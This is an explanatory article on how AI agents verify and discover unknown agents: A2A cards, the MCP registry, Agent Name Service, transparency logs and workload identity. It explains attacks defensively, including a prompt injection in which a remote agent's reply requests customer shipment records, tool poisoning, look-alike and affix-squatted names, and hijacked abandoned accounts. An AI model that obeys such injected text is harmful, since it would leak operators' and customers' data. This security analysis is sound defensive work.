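# Agents that call unknown agents: identity, registration, discovery and vetting without prior trust

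## What happens when an agent calls a stranger

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out through other programs. Many agents work only with programs that their own developers chose and tested. Since 2025, shared protocols have also let an agent find and call other developers' agents in the middle of a job, including agents whose operators its own operator has never dealt with. Such a call raises the usual questions of doing business with strangers: who they are, whether they can do the work, how much information they should see, and who is responsible for the result. Software has to settle most of these questions in seconds, often with no person watching.

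### The parties

In an agent, the language model controls the course of action, according to Wibowo and Polyzos's *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025, revised 2026), whereas a fixed workflow follows steps that a programmer set in advance. The agent acts through tools, which are functions it can call, such as reading a file or sending an email. It may also learn a task by loading a skill, which is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code. A registry is a list or marketplace where people enter agents, tools or skills so that others can find them.

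An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. The user is whoever the agent acts for. If a traveller asks an airline's agent to change a flight, the traveller is the user and the airline is the operator.

Suppose a freight company runs an agent at freight.example for its own use. The company has to declare 40 products to customs, and each product needs a customs code, the number that determines which duty and rules apply to it. None of the agent's tools can assign these codes, so it searches and finds another agent at codes.example that offers to do it. Nobody at the freight company has heard of codes.example or knows who runs it. The freight agent can read the company's shipment records, which hold customers' names and prices next to the product descriptions, so the company risks exposing that data as well as getting wrong codes.

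### What MCP and A2A standardise

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, standardises how an agent uses tools. The agent's software requests a list of tools from an MCP server, the program that offers them. The server returns a description of each tool in ordinary language, with the format for calling it, and the software passes these descriptions to the model. When the model picks a tool, the software sends the call and adds the result to the text the model is working from. Before MCP, developers often had to write a separate connector for each data source. By mid-2026 they had reportedly put more than 10,000 MCP servers into production.

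Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that agents use to call other agents. Google published it in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, launched it as one of its projects that June. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026 and that A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, on 17 August. He counts more than 150 supporting organisations. An agent that accepts a job over A2A will typically call MCP servers to do it.

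The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets two agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. This suits companies that want to keep their methods private, but it also means that freight.example cannot see the model, the data or any further agents behind codes.example.

A call begins when the client, here the freight agent, fetches the other agent's Agent Card, a file that describes the agent and how to reach it. The client then sends its request in a message. The remote agent either answers directly or opens a task, which has an identifier and passes through named states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed". It can also interrupt the task to ask the client for authentication or for more input than it first sent. The remote agent returns the finished product, here a list of 40 codes, as what the protocol calls an artifact.

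An agent normally publishes its card at a fixed path on its own domain, /.well-known/agent-card.json. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the fields that version 1.0 requires, and a card for codes.example could consist of those alone. It would look like this in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "Customs Code Finder",
  "description": "Assigns customs codes to products.",
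  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://codes.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "classify",
    "name": "Classify products",
    "description": "Returns a customs code for each product.",
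    "tags": ["customs", "trade"]
  }]
}
```

The interface entry gives the address for requests and the message format. The "skills" on a card are advertised abilities and are unrelated to the skill packages that an agent loads. A routing agent reads these skills when it decides where to send work. A card may also add sample requests to them, which Ghumare likens to "product copy".

The card's optional fields include the provider, login methods and signatures, so a card can meet the specification without naming the organisation behind the agent. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference, a trimmed version of the format, requires only the name, description, interfaces, version and skills.

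Cards are public by design, since a new client has to read one before it has a login. According to Atlassian's *Agent Card schema*, the software company serves its Rovo agent's card to anyone who requests it, though still at the path A2A used before renaming it. Public access makes cards easy to find but does not guarantee that their contents are accurate. Wibowo and Polyzos point out that on an open network a malicious agent can list invented abilities on its card or copy the identity of a reputable service.

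A2A leaves much of this to others. In mid-2025 the A2A Project's *Agent discovery* guide described registries and direct configuration as other ways to get a card, and noted that the protocol defined no standard interface for registries. When Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation, it listed agent identity, delegated authority (giving an agent some of one's own permissions), security and reputation among the topics for further standards.

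### Signatures, certificates, hashes and domain names

Most schemes for checking an agent rely on four older internet technologies. One is the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name such as codes.example into the numeric address of a computer. Whoever controls a domain sets its DNS records and so decides which computer the name points to. Registering a domain is cheap and takes minutes, so a plausible name is weak evidence of who is behind it.

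A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are two long, mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. Signing software combines the private key with a file to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. A match shows that someone holding the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the contents are true. If the operator of codes.example signs a card that promises accurate codes, the signature will be valid even if the codes are inaccurate.

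A certificate ties the public key to its owner's name through a signed statement from a third party, the certificate authority. For an ordinary web certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain. The freight agent can then be confident that its encrypted connection ends at codes.example and not at an impostor in between, but the certificate doesn't show who runs codes.example or whether they know anything about customs.

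A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and with a sound formula nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. A reviewer who records the hash of a skill can later confirm that an agent is loading the copy that passed review. If publishers also enter their hashes in a transparency log, a public record that can be added to but not edited, outsiders can detect a secret change. These checks work for anything an agent can download, but they do little for a remote agent, because the operator can replace the whole program behind the card at codes.example without changing the card's hash.

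Version 1.0 of A2A lets publishers sign the card itself, and clients should verify any signature they find. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from the software vendor API7, adds that each client needs a policy on whose signatures to accept. Between business partners, that policy is a short list of known keys. The freight company has no reason to have a key for codes.example on its list, so even a valid signature would do little to help its agent decide whether to trust the card.

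### Text that a model may obey

A conventional program reads a customs code from the expected place in the reply and ignores or rejects the rest. A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and any outside content as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts have authority. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing text in the agent's input that makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. A reply from codes.example might contain 40 correct codes followed by a line asking for the full shipment records "for verification". An agent that complies leaks customers' names and prices through its own legitimate tools.

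Developers can tell the model in its standing instructions to ignore such requests. Wibowo and Polyzos consider this insufficient, because attackers can exploit the same readiness to follow instructions that makes a model useful. They also want checks outside the model, in case it follows such a request anyway.

Hostile text can also reach an agent before the stranger replies, through an Agent Card, a registry entry, a skill or a tool description (security researchers call the last case tool poisoning). The agent is therefore exposed from the start, because it reads a card written by the stranger to decide whether to deal with the stranger at all.

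### Zero trust, and where agents strain it

Companies used to guard the edge of their networks and trust whatever was inside, so an intruder who got past the edge could move about freely. Zero trust drops that assumption. The standard account is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It asks an organisation to act as if an attacker were already on its network, and never to trust a request just because of where it comes from.

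A policy decision point approves or denies each request, and a policy enforcement point between the requester and the resource opens, monitors and closes the connection accordingly. Suppose an employee's laptop requests a payroll file. The enforcement point holds the request while the decision point checks who is asking, the state of the laptop, the time of day and the account's usual behavior. If the request is approved, the employee gets access to that file alone, with only the permissions the job needs, perhaps to read it but not edit it.

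Rose and colleagues illustrate the older habit with an airport, where passengers clear one checkpoint and are then all trusted equally in the boarding area. They call such an area an implicit trust zone. Zero trust aims to shrink these zones by moving the check as close as possible to whatever it protects, ideally checking every request. The document's tenets are a little looser. They grant access per session and allow the evaluation to have happened "sometime recently", with fresh checks when policy requires them, for instance after unusual activity.

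An agent fits this scheme in principle, because Rose and colleagues include applications and other non-human entities among the requesters. The scheme is poorly suited to dealings between strangers. Rose and colleagues limit the tenets to work inside an organisation or with partner organisations, and exclude anonymous public business because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders. The freight company can put an enforcement point in front of its shipment records, but it cannot monitor the computers at codes.example in the way the tenets require for its own and associated equipment. It also has no record of those computers' past behaviour to compare with their present behaviour.

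This is harder when an agent picks its partner at run time, because access policies usually name the permitted parties, or at least the kinds of party, before anyone makes a request. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes discovery as one more action in the agent's working loop, in which the agent queries a source for something to meet a need that comes up during the task. The freight company's security staff could not have reviewed codes.example beforehand, because nobody knew it would come up until the agent searched. They could only have written rules about what sort of stranger the agent may use, and for what.

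Access control also gives little protection once it has approved a connection. It can establish that a reply comes from codes.example and that the freight agent may receive it. That is enough for most software, which treats a description in the reply only as data, but an agent may follow the description as a command.

Finally, the agent uses its permissions without a person watching. If injected text leads the freight agent to send out the shipment records, the request reaches the decision point from the right agent with valid credentials. A human clerk might wonder why a classification service needs to know what the customers paid. Rose and colleagues provide for behavioural signals, such as departures from normal usage, which might well catch a bulk export at three in the morning. These signals are less likely to catch a small, plausible request, especially from an agent whose work changes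 from day to day.

### One errand, step by step

Wibowo and Polyzos divide the safety of an open network of agents into four parts: the protocols by which agents communicate, registration and discovery, the vetting of what is discovered, and governance, which includes tracing actions to someone who can answer for them. Their paper surveys existing work, so it classifies the problems but doesn't measure them. The division is still useful because one part can work while another fails. The agent at codes.example could follow A2A exactly, be listed in a well-run registry under its true name, and still return bad codes. The freight company's errand can go wrong in at least nine places between start and finish.

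| Step | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Proving identity | An impostor runs codes.example under the name of a known customs service. |
| Entering a registry | The registry lists the agent without checking its claims, or keeps the entry after the domain changes hands. |
| Searching | The search returns an agent that advertises customs codes and cannot assign them. |
| Choosing | A seller words its description so that the model prefers it to better candidates. |
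| Inspecting tools and skills | A helper package from codes.example contains hidden instructions or harmful code. |
| Judging the remote agent | The agent classifies a few test products correctly and the real 40 carelessly. |
| Granting authority | The freight agent hands over a credential that opens all the shipment records. |
| Receiving the answer | The reply contains wrong codes, or text that redirects the freight agent. |
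| Tracing responsibility | Customs rejects a declaration weeks later, and nobody can establish whose agent chose the code. |

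## Proving who an agent is

When codes.example answers the freight agent, the question "who is this?" can refer to any of five things: the software, the running copy that took the call, the company that operates it, the user it works for, or a sub-agent it started to do part of the job. The operator of codes.example might run 500 copies of one program for 500 customers, and any copy might start other agents to look up some of the products. A check that identifies the program doesn't show which copy replied or who is responsible for the reply.

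### Software and its running copies

Standards engineers have not agreed on which of these an identifier should stand for. Most of their work builds on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a service. An authorization server issues the program a token, which the program shows with each request. In November 2026 the IETF's OAuth working group held a joint session in San Francisco with WIMSE, a group that works on identities for running software. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) writes that the session examined the assumptions behind OAuth's client identifiers. She thinks the field has often failed to distinguish a piece of software from an instance, or single running copy, of it.

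The confusion predates that session. WIMSE's architecture draft, listed in the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, defines a workload as software running for a specific purpose, with one or more running instances, so a workload's identity may cover one copy or thousands. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), a participant complained in June that people used different words for the same thing, including "AI agent" and "instance". Another participant had used a language model to search for drafts on agents and delegation and found 32 from the previous six months.

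*OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) describes platforms that register a single client identifier and run many agents under it, so that every service they call can identify only the platform. Suppose a hidden instruction hijacks one of the 500 copies at codes.example, and that copy starts to misuse a tariff database. The database's owner sees the same identifier for all 500 copies and has to block all of them or none.

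McGuinness proposes that each copy also get its own identifier, independent of its signing key, so that it can replace the key and keep its identity. The evidence for a copy may name the main model it is set up to use, and that statement stays true even if the copy sends individual operations to other models. A sub-agent that needs its own token has to present its own evidence. The token then lists the agent that started it, so a hijacked copy can't hide its identity by starting a new agent.

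These statements are only as trustworthy as whoever makes them, typically the platform itself. McGuinness distinguishes such self-attestation from evidence rooted in special hardware and from statements by an independent party, and would forbid platforms from presenting self-attestation as either of the other two. The proposal adds no rules for chains of agents that cross from one platform to another, as when freight.example calls codes.example.

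Different parties also need to know different things about an agent. Flanagan points out that a service can confirm that an agent is authorised to do something without learning which person authorised it, and that identifying agents can expose the people who use them. The freight company most needs to know who the operator is, because it can only complain to or sue a person or an organisation. The available schemes mostly identify something narrower, namely whoever controls a name or a key.

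### A name anchored in a domain

Agent Name Service (ANS) is the name of two quite different designs for giving agents names that others can check. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, proposed a directory with its own name format, such as a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa. "AcmeCorp" here is not a domain, so they wanted a new authority to register such names, much as ICANN coordinates domain names. Each agent had one certificate. A central service looked the agent up, verified its signature and certificate, and gave the caller an address.

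*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of this in April. A name now consists of a version and a domain, so version 1.0.0 of the agent at codes.example would be ans://v1.0.0.codes.example. The domain name system already keeps two parties from holding the same domain, so a second naming authority is not needed. Callers now do the verification themselves, and separate services handle search.

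The newer design requires less evidence about the company behind an agent. The 2025 paper required the registration authority, the organisation that admits agents, to validate the applicant's legal entity. The authority now has to confirm only that the applicant controls the domain, and checking the organisation is optional. This is faster because software can test control of a domain without human help. Courtney and colleagues set a target of under two minutes for processing a typical activation.

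ANS is in use but unfinished. The news site It's FOSS reports that GoDaddy, which sells domain names, was running it months before the Linux Foundation became involved in mid-2026. The specification is an individual submission to the IETF with an expiry date of 15 October 2026, and the project still describes its specifications as drafts on its website. *Agent Name System (ANS)* (Song and Yuan, 2026), an unrelated proposal with the same initials, expired in September.

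Suppose the operator of codes.example wants to register. It creates its own key pairs and sends the registration authority only the public keys, so the authority never handles the private keys. The operator also sends the domain, the version and at least one address for requests.

The authority then checks whether the operator controls the domain using ACME, a protocol that web certificate authorities already use. It issues a random value, and the operator has to publish a matching one in the DNS records of codes.example or at a set path on its website. Only someone who can edit the DNS records or the website can pass, but that includes a thief who has broken into the operator's DNS account.

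A public certificate authority then issues the Server Certificate, an ordinary web certificate for codes.example that stays in use when the version changes. A private certificate authority issues the Identity Certificate, which covers the full name with its version. Industry rules forbid names of this form in publicly trusted server certificates, so ordinary software doesn't recognise the Identity Certificate. Checking it requires first installing the private authority's root certificate.

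Finally, the registration authority signs a record of the registration and enters it in a transparency log. The record holds the agent's name, hashes ("fingerprints") of both certificates, the method of the domain check and the time. If the operator submitted a description of the agent, such as one taken from its Agent Card, the record also includes a hash of that description. The operator then adds DNS records that point callers to the card and the log entry. The operator is supposed to register a new version, with a new Identity Certificate and log entry, whenever it changes the software.

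### What the caller checks

Courtney and colleagues define three levels of checking, called Bronze, Silver and Gold. At Bronze, the freight agent validates the web certificate, as a browser would, to confirm that it is connected to codes.example.

Silver adds a comparison with the DNS, where the operator publishes the certificate's fingerprint. The agent confirms that the certificate it received has the same fingerprint. This comparison catches certificates that a careless or corrupt authority issued to the wrong party. It works only if the domain uses DNSSEC, a system that signs DNS records so that nobody can alter them in transit. Without DNSSEC, the agent falls back on the first check.

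At Gold, the agent also follows the DNS record to the log entry. It verifies that the entry is in the log, that the registration is still active, and that the certificate's fingerprint matches the one in the entry. If the operator has attached a signed receipt from the log to its metadata, the agent can verify the entry without contacting the log.

The levels describe what a caller did. Two callers of the same agent can reach different levels, so an operator can't truthfully advertise its agent as "Gold".

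A caller can carry out these steps and still be misled, because the operator of codes.example writes its own DNS records and could point them to a log it runs itself. *ans-verify 0.1.3*, a software library for checking ANS registrations, accepts any log address it finds in the DNS unless the developer supplies a list of trusted hosts, which its documentation recommends. The freight company therefore has to choose which logs to trust before its agent calls any unknown agents, much as browser makers choose which certificate authorities to accept.

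Courtney and colleagues also let a caller that can't reach the log continue with only the first two checks, if it records the downgrade. Someone who can block access to the log could use that rule to weaken the check. A cautious operator would have its agent refuse the call instead, at least when the data is sensitive.

A calling agent presents its Identity Certificate, which shows its version, but the agent it calls presents only a Server Certificate, which is the same for every version. During an upgrade, the old and new versions can both be active, and the Server Certificate then matches both log entries. The freight agent can tell from this check that it has reached codes.example, but not which registered version is answering.

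### How a log proves an entry

A log could hold a million registrations, and the freight agent shouldn't have to download them all to confirm one. The log's operator instead arranges hashes in a tree, called a Merkle tree after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. It hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, the root. For eight entries, with H as the hash formula, the calculation looks like this:

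```text
h1, h2, ... h8        the hash of each entry

h12 = H(h1, h2)       h34 = H(h3, h4)
h56 = H(h5, h6)       h78 = H(h7, h8)

h1234 = H(h12, h34)   h5678 = H(h56, h78)

root  = H(h1234, h5678)
```

Suppose codes.example is entry 3. The log sends the entry and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The freight agent hashes the entry to get h3, combines that with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678 to get the root. It compares its result with the root that the log's operator signed. If anybody has changed the entry, h3 and every hash above it will differ, so the result won't match the signed root.

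The proof for a log of *n* entries needs log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, so each doubling of the log adds only one hash. A million entries need 20 hashes, and a billion need about 30, which take up less than a kilobyte.

This shows that an entry is in the log today. To show that nobody has rewritten earlier entries, the operator signs a new root at intervals and can use a similar chain of hashes to prove that the newer tree contains the older one unchanged. Outsiders have to keep old roots to check this. They also have to compare their roots with one another, because a dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show different callers valid proofs from different versions.

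Courtney and colleagues propose publishing each root, with a timestamp, on a distributed ledger that the log's operator doesn't control. A thief who stole the log's signing key could sign false roots but couldn't backdate them in the ledger. They concede that the protection against forged entries fails if the registration authority and the log's operator collude, and one company may run both. Such a company could still enter a false registration, but the published roots would stop it from backdating the entry or quietly deleting it later.

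A log also doesn't keep out false statements. If a thief breaks into the DNS account for codes.example and registers that name, the log will record the registration just as it would an honest one. The real operator can discover the fraud there only if it or someone else is watching for entries under its name.

### Signed cards, DIDs and workload identities

An operator that doesn't want to register anywhere can sign its Agent Card, as version 1.0 of A2A allows. The signature covers the card's contents in a standard form, so a change in spacing doesn't invalidate it. A label in the signature identifies the key, and the signer may add a web address where clients can fetch it. But if the operator of codes.example writes the card and also chooses where the client gets the key, a valid signature shows only that the card was signed with that key. The client must therefore already know the key or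 get it only from a source the client trusts.

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its owner can create without asking a central registry. Most kinds lead to a document listing the owner's current public keys. The name did:web:codes.example leads to a file on the website codes.example, so it depends on the domain and its web certificate, just as ANS does. Other kinds record the keys on a blockchain, which removes the dependence on a domain but means callers must be able to read that blockchain. The simplest kind, did:key, consists of the public key itself, so its owner can't change the key without changing the name.

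DIDs have met resistance among the engineers who maintain OAuth. Minutes of a July working-group meeting (IETF, 2025) record objections to including DIDs in a format for digital credentials. One participant thought they would make the format more complex and confusing, and another thought ordinary certificates were perfectly good. These objections were about complexity in one format, so they don't show that DIDs are unsafe for agents. Courtney and colleagues list DIDs as future work, as a way for an agent to keep its reputation across versions.

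Workload identity comes from company data centres, where thousands of programs have to recognise one another. The best-known standard is SPIFFE, under which the freight company's agent might be called spiffe://freight.example/customs-agent. A server inside the company checks where a program is running, such as the machine and container, and issues it a credential that soon expires. Developers therefore don't have to store a permanent password in a file. *Assembly Required*, an article from IDPro, an association of identity professionals, calls that practice an anti-pattern.

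A draft published at the IETF in July 2026 treats an AI agent as a workload and applies SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth to it. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey et al., 2026) requires a program to prove that it holds the matching private key whenever it uses its credential. An attacker who copies only the credential, perhaps from an error log, can't use it.

The table compares the four approaches, taking did:web as the example of a DID.

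| Scheme | Whom the caller must trust | What a thief can do with the agent's private key | How the operator replaces the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | The domain system, the registration authority, both certificate authorities and the log's operator | Pose as the agent when making calls, or when receiving calls diverted from the real address, until callers learn that the certificate is no longer valid | Creates a new key, passes the domain check again and obtains a new certificate and log entry |
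| Signed Agent Card | Whoever supplied the public key | Sign a false card that sends clients to another address, if they can be led to fetch it | Signs the card with a new key; clients that keep their own list of keys must update it |
| did:web | The domain system and whoever controls the website | Pose as the agent until the owner removes the key and callers fetch the new document | Edits the document on its website |
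| SPIFFE | The organisation that runs the issuing server | Pose as the program until the credential expires, often within hours | The issuing software supplies new credentials automatically |

SPIFFE best limits the damage from a stolen key but helps least with a stranger. Before the freight agent can check a SPIFFE credential from codes.example, the freight company has to accept codes.example's issuing server as an authority. The company then knows that codes.example vouches for its own programs. This is useful between partners who have already decided to deal with each other, but it does little to help the freight company decide whether to deal with codes.example.

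Theft of the domain would be worse than theft of a key. Someone who takes over the account that controls codes.example can pass a new ANS domain check and publish a new did:web document, and both will look valid. A client that already had the operator's card-signing key would detect the takeover, because the thief couldn't sign a new card with that key, but the freight company doesn't have the operator's key.

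### What codes.example has proved

If codes.example has registered with ANS and the freight agent completes all three checks, using a log its operator chose in advance, the agent has good evidence that someone controlled the domain when the registration authority tested it. It also has good evidence that the computer at the other end of the connection holds the private key for the domain's certificate. The checks also show that the operator of codes.example declared a version 1.0.0 at a recorded time and that the registration is still active.

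None of this establishes which company an agent is dealing with. Courtney and colleagues' draft opens with a payment agent that has to send $50,000 to a supplier and meets a convincing fake with a look-alike domain and a valid web certificate. The fake controls its domain, so it could also register with ANS and would then pass at Gold. Optional evidence, such as a Legal Entity Identifier (a standard code for companies) or a certificate whose issuer has checked the organisation, could expose the fake, but only if the payment agent knows which organisation it is looking for. The freight agent wants a customs classifier and has no particular company in mind, so it has no expected name to compare with the one on the certificate.

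The checks don't establish that the software is unchanged either. In the ANS specification, Courtney and colleagues write that their three mechanisms prove only which version an operator declared, and when. They list evidence of which program is actually running, such as attestation by special hardware, under future work. Two articles go further than the specification supports. Biometric Update's *Linux Foundation unveils DNS-based identity standard for AI agents* relays the claim that ANS detects whether an agent's code remains unchanged, and GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* claims that auditors can use the log to prove which version of the code handled a transaction.

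If the operator of codes.example switched to a cheaper model tonight without reporting it, the freight agent's checks would give the same result tomorrow. Courtney and colleagues describe almost this case, a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model, as a reason for building ANS. They require a new version for every change, which helps when operators follow the rule.

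No one has tested whether the agent can classify a product or will handle the shipment data honestly. The Agent Name Service project tells developers on its page *Verifiable identity for AI agents* that "Applications still decide what a peer may do." Flanagan makes the same distinction for OAuth, where knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether to allow it.

A verified name is still useful. If the codes are wrong, the freight company can block codes.example, warn others about it and keep a record that ties the bad answers to that domain. These measures do little to deter an operator with nothing invested in its name, because it can abandon codes.example and register another domain the same afternoon.

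## Entering, renewing and removing a registry entry

Even if its domain passes every check, codes.example will get no customers until other agents can find it, so its operator also wants an entry in a registry. An entry records what someone declared on a particular day, and it stays the same even though the domain, the software and the company behind it can all change later.

The official MCP Registry shows how this works in practice. Model Context Protocol (2025), the project behind the protocol, opened the registry as a preview in September 2025, with no guarantee that its data would last. In late 2026 the documentation still called it a preview and warned that its data might be reset. The registry's backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and GitHub, the code-hosting site. The registry lists MCP servers, not A2A agents, so suppose the operator of codes.example also offers its classifier as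 an MCP server, which other agents can call as a tool.

### Claiming a name

The operator describes the server in a file called server.json, which might look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "name": "example.codes/classifier",
  "title": "Customs Code Finder",
  "description": "Assigns customs codes to products.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "remotes": [{
    "type": "streamable-http",
    "url": "https://codes.example/mcp"
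  }]
}
```

The part of the name before the slash is the namespace. For a domain owner, the namespace is the domain with its parts in reverse order. A publisher without a domain can use a GitHub account, and the namespace is then "io.github." followed by the account name.

The Model Context Protocol instructions for publishers describe two ways to prove control of a domain. In both, the operator creates a new key pair and puts the public key either in the DNS records of codes.example or in a file at a fixed path on its website. The operator's publishing tool then signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry fetches the public key to check the signature. GitHub users log in instead. To publish under an organisation's GitHub name, a person must now be one of the organisation's owners. Previously, any member could publish or overwrite servers under that name.

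The registry accepts a signature that matches any valid key in the domain's DNS records. If the operator changes keys and forgets to delete the old record, anyone with a copy of the old private key can still publish as codes.example.

Many Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers are packages that users download and run on their own computers. According to the MCP guide to package types, the publisher of a package on npm, a large public store of JavaScript software, has to write the server's registry name inside the package. Only someone who can edit the package can do that, so a stranger can't list it as their own.

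The registry makes no equivalent check for remote servers, which run on the operator's computers. According to the Model Context Protocol page on remote servers, the registry doesn't verify who controls the web address in an entry, and several names may list the same address. A stranger could list https://codes.example/mcp under their own GitHub name. The entry would work because it leads to the real service, but the stranger could later publish a version that leads elsewhere.

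The checks have also had bugs. The registry normally looks for a matching label inside a container image, which is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Before version 1.7.9, the registry software skipped this step whenever the image store returned a "too many requests" error, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Any publisher could then list someone else's image. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026) describes another flaw that let anyone who ran or broke into one copy of the registry reuse a victim's GitHub login token at another copy and publish under the victim's name.

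### What the registry leaves to others

The registry stores only metadata: each server's name, description, location and instructions for running it. The code stays on npm, in another package store or on the operator's machines. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* leaves security scanning to the package stores and to aggregators, which are marketplaces that copy the entries and may add their own ratings or scans. Agents are supposed to search these marketplaces instead of the registry.

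The freight agent would therefore probably find codes.example in a marketplace. If the classifier were an npm package, both npm and the marketplace could scan its code. With a remote server, neither has code to scan, so the marketplace can only read the entry and send test requests.

The maintainers also remove very little. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers take down illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work at all. They leave up servers that duplicate others, have known security holes or are buggy, so a classifier that returns wrong customs codes would be allowed to stay.

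### Look-alike names

A namespace stops strangers from publishing as example.codes, but they can still register a similar name, such as a GitHub account called codes-example, that people or agents will mistake for it. This is called name squatting. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists look-alike names alongside registries that don't verify publishers at all. It also describes registries that exempt servers marked "local" from verification, which an attacker can avoid by marking a server as local.

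In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) looked for similar names among 67,057 MCP servers. They collected the servers from six public registries in late June and early July 2025, before the official registry opened. On npm, one of the six, developers often mark an MCP server by adding "mcp" or "mcp-server" to a product's name. No rule governs these additions, so an attacker can publish package-mcp-server next to the genuine package-mcp. Li and Gao call this affix-squatting because the attacker spells the product's name correctly and changes only the addition.

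They found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in this way, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different developers. Many of these similarities are probably innocent, since two people may each write a connector for the same product. But a user who sees both names cannot tell which one the product's maker published.

### Letting only an administrator register tools

*Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025) proposes a stricter registry for use inside companies. It defines tool squatting as registering or describing a tool deceptively to mislead agents. In the proposed design, only an administrator can enter an agent or tool, after a security review, and agents can find only those entries.

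This would keep out most impostors, but also codes.example. The freight agent couldn't have found the service in the middle of its job, and the service would no longer be unknown once an administrator had reviewed it.

The registry also gives each tool a trust score, based on criteria such as the software's version, known vulnerabilities in the libraries it uses and whether anyone still maintains it. The score can change as people discover new flaws. An agent refuses tools that score below the threshold for its task, so it might require a higher score for payroll data than for a weather forecast.

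These criteria measure how well developers maintain the software, not whether the tool does what it claims or gives correct answers. Narajala and colleagues describe a rogue administrator who registers a tool called SecureCodeAnalyzerV2, which requests access to all of a company's code and plants backdoors in it. Such a tool could be new, use only libraries without known flaws and receive regular updates. It might outscore a legitimate tool whose developer is slow to update it.

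In another example from Narajala and colleagues, an insider edits the description of a tool that collects sales data so that agents also send a copy of the data to an outside "backup" service. The edit would not change any of the criteria they list. The rogue administrator would also defeat the approval step, so they want companies to keep monitoring tools after approval. They base their claim that the registry prevents squatting on its design, not on trials against attackers.

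### Updates without an expiry date

Once the operator of codes.example has published version 1.0.0, nobody can edit that version's description or address. To change anything, the operator publishes a new file with a new version number, according to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The registry therefore keeps an accurate record of what the operator declared, but the program behind the address can still change unnoticed, as it can with a signed card.

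The documentation doesn't describe an expiry date or a renewal process. The registry checks control of the name when someone publishes, so an entry can remain after its owner loses the domain. If the operator lets codes.example lapse and a stranger buys it, the old entry will send agents to the stranger's server. The stranger can also pass the domain check and publish version 1.0.1 under the old name.

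Reviewers need to know how quickly entries change, because a review covers only the text they read. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) rebuilt 120 snapshots of the official registry covering 30 April to 28 July 2026, when it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers. About three-quarters of the servers' entries never changed in that time. Among servers present at the start of a 30-day period, about 12% had some change to their entry within those 30 days, and only 3.3% had a change to the description.

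Bharti tested whether a reviewer with limited time could catch changed descriptions by rechecking the servers that had changed most often. Rechecking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions later changed. Few servers had changed their descriptions before, so the ranking gave little information about most of them. About half of the changes came from servers that joined after he made the ranking.

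He recommends storing a hash of each description and rechecking the description when the hash changes, which happened about 39 times a day. He would also recheck the whole registry regularly, which means about 2,700 checks a day if done weekly or 630 if done monthly. Both methods cover only the registry's own description, which is limited to 100 characters, and not the tool descriptions that the server sends to an agent.

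Bharti also looked at a scanner he runs himself and found that 747 of its 18,543 published verdicts referred to text no longer in the registry. About half of these were already out of date when the scanner issued them, because it had worked from an old copy. Bharti hasn't released this data, so nobody else can check the figures. But the problem could affect any marketplace that shows a "scanned" badge without identifying the text that was scanned.

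### Hijacking an abandoned account

An attacker can exploit an old entry instead of creating a new one if the old entry points to an address that anybody can claim. Four of the registries that Li and Gao studied only index and link to code stored elsewhere. Of the 52,539 servers they collected from these four, 99% are on GitHub, where a project's address consists of an account name and a project name.

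If a developer deletes the GitHub account hosting a registered project, the registry keeps the entry but its link stops working. After 90 days, GitHub lets anyone register the account name again. An attacker can take the name and create a project with the old title, and the registry entry then leads to the attacker's code as if the original developer had published it. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links, 212 of which pointed to accounts they judged open to registration.

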